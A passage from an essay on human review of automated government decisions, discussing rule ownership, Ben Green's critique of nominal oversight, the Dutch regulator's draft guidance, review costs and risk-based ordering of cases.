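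The owner, like the reviewer, should answer only for what they can control. A junior manager who can't change the specification, hire staff or suspend the software would be a second crumple zone, blamed for failures they couldn't prevent. The supplier may also hold some of the control, and respondents asked whether an organisation can demand changes from an outside developer at all. It usually can before it signs the contract, so the person who signs should answer for any power the contract gives away.

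### Does the reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he observes that legislators often allow a government to use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. If people can't provide the oversight the rules expect, the condition doesn't protect anyone. It may still reassure the public, "alleviating scrutiny of government algorithms" while their faults remain. Agencies and suppliers can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

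Some respondents to the Dutch consultation similarly worried that involving reviewers could make a system look legitimate while making it harder to hold to account.

Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that the algorithm suits the decision at all and to produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. In the disability office, the ministry would have had to test the software on poor scans, publish the results, and show that a reviewer with four minutes catches enough errors to matter. It might have struggled to show that the software or the review worked, and the claimant might have kept her money.

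The Dutch draft expressly leaves aside whether an algorithm is appropriate for a particular process, a question that comes before all the measures in the draft. The regulator cautions against tunnel vision, because an organisation that perfects its human intervention may never ask whether the decision itself is unethical. For example, a ministry could give its reviewers an hour per case and full access to the file, but still have them apply an unethical rule.

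Green's argument is very strong against nominal review but weaker against review that an institution has tested. If careful review rescues 168 people a month, an institution would have little reason to abandon it because other offices review cases in name only. Justification in advance can also become nominal. Australia's Cabinet considered Robodebt before it began, but the proposal it saw didn't mention averaging. A committee that meets once and sees only what the agency selects is in much the same position as a reviewer who sees only the extracted figure. Approvals would be safer if they expired after a year or two unless the audits supported renewing them.

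### Cost and inconsistency

If each reviewer costs 5,000 dollars a month, employing five instead of one costs an extra 20,000 dollars. The four extra reviewers prevent 120 wrongful refusals, at about 167 dollars each. If the benefit is worth 800 dollars a month, a wrongly refused claimant loses more than that in a week. A finance ministry might also count the 120 benefits as a cost, but the office already owed that money.

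At the same wage, a 20-minute review costs about ten dollars, which would be absurd to spend on a disputed claim of five dollars. A doctor's time costs far more than a benefit officer's. An institution that finds proper review too expensive for small claims can still pay them, as Cigna often did before PxDx made refusals cheap. It can't reasonably call a claim too small to examine and then refuse it on the ground that an examination found it unjustified.

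An office that can afford only one reviewer can still choose how to use that person's time. Carefully reviewing 480 cases picked at random would catch about 34 errors, fewer than the 48 caught by hurrying through all 2,400. But if the office could pick 480 files in which 30 per cent of the refusals were wrong, and the errors were no harder to spot, careful review would catch about 101. Files with poor scans would be an obvious place to start.

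The simulation with AI agents offers modest support for ordering the work this way. When there was too much to audit, the auditor covered fewer cases but judged those it reached about as well as before. Sending it the riskiest cases first, with the same capacity, raised coverage from 66 to 92 per cent. The share of biased decisions it caught rose from 56 to 79 per cent, though that difference could be due to chance. Human reviewers get tired, so their judgement may suffer more under pressure. The office would also have to admit that the other 1,920 refusals were automated, and give those claimants the strong appeal rights due when no one has reviewed a decision.

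Some people prefer software because it treats everyone alike, while human reviewers may decide the same case differently. The Dutch regulator concedes that human bias can sometimes be a reason to use an algorithm.

Consistency has little value when the software consistently misreads poor scans. A reviewer who corrects the figure to the 20 that the doctor wrote isn't treating the claimant more generously than anyone else. Inconsistency is a problem where the rule calls for judgement. The office could have two reviewers independently decide the same 100 files each month, then discuss every file they disagreed on. If most of the disagreements were about claimants who lean on a wall, the owner of the rule could settle the question in a sentence, and all five reviewers could apply the answer the next morning.
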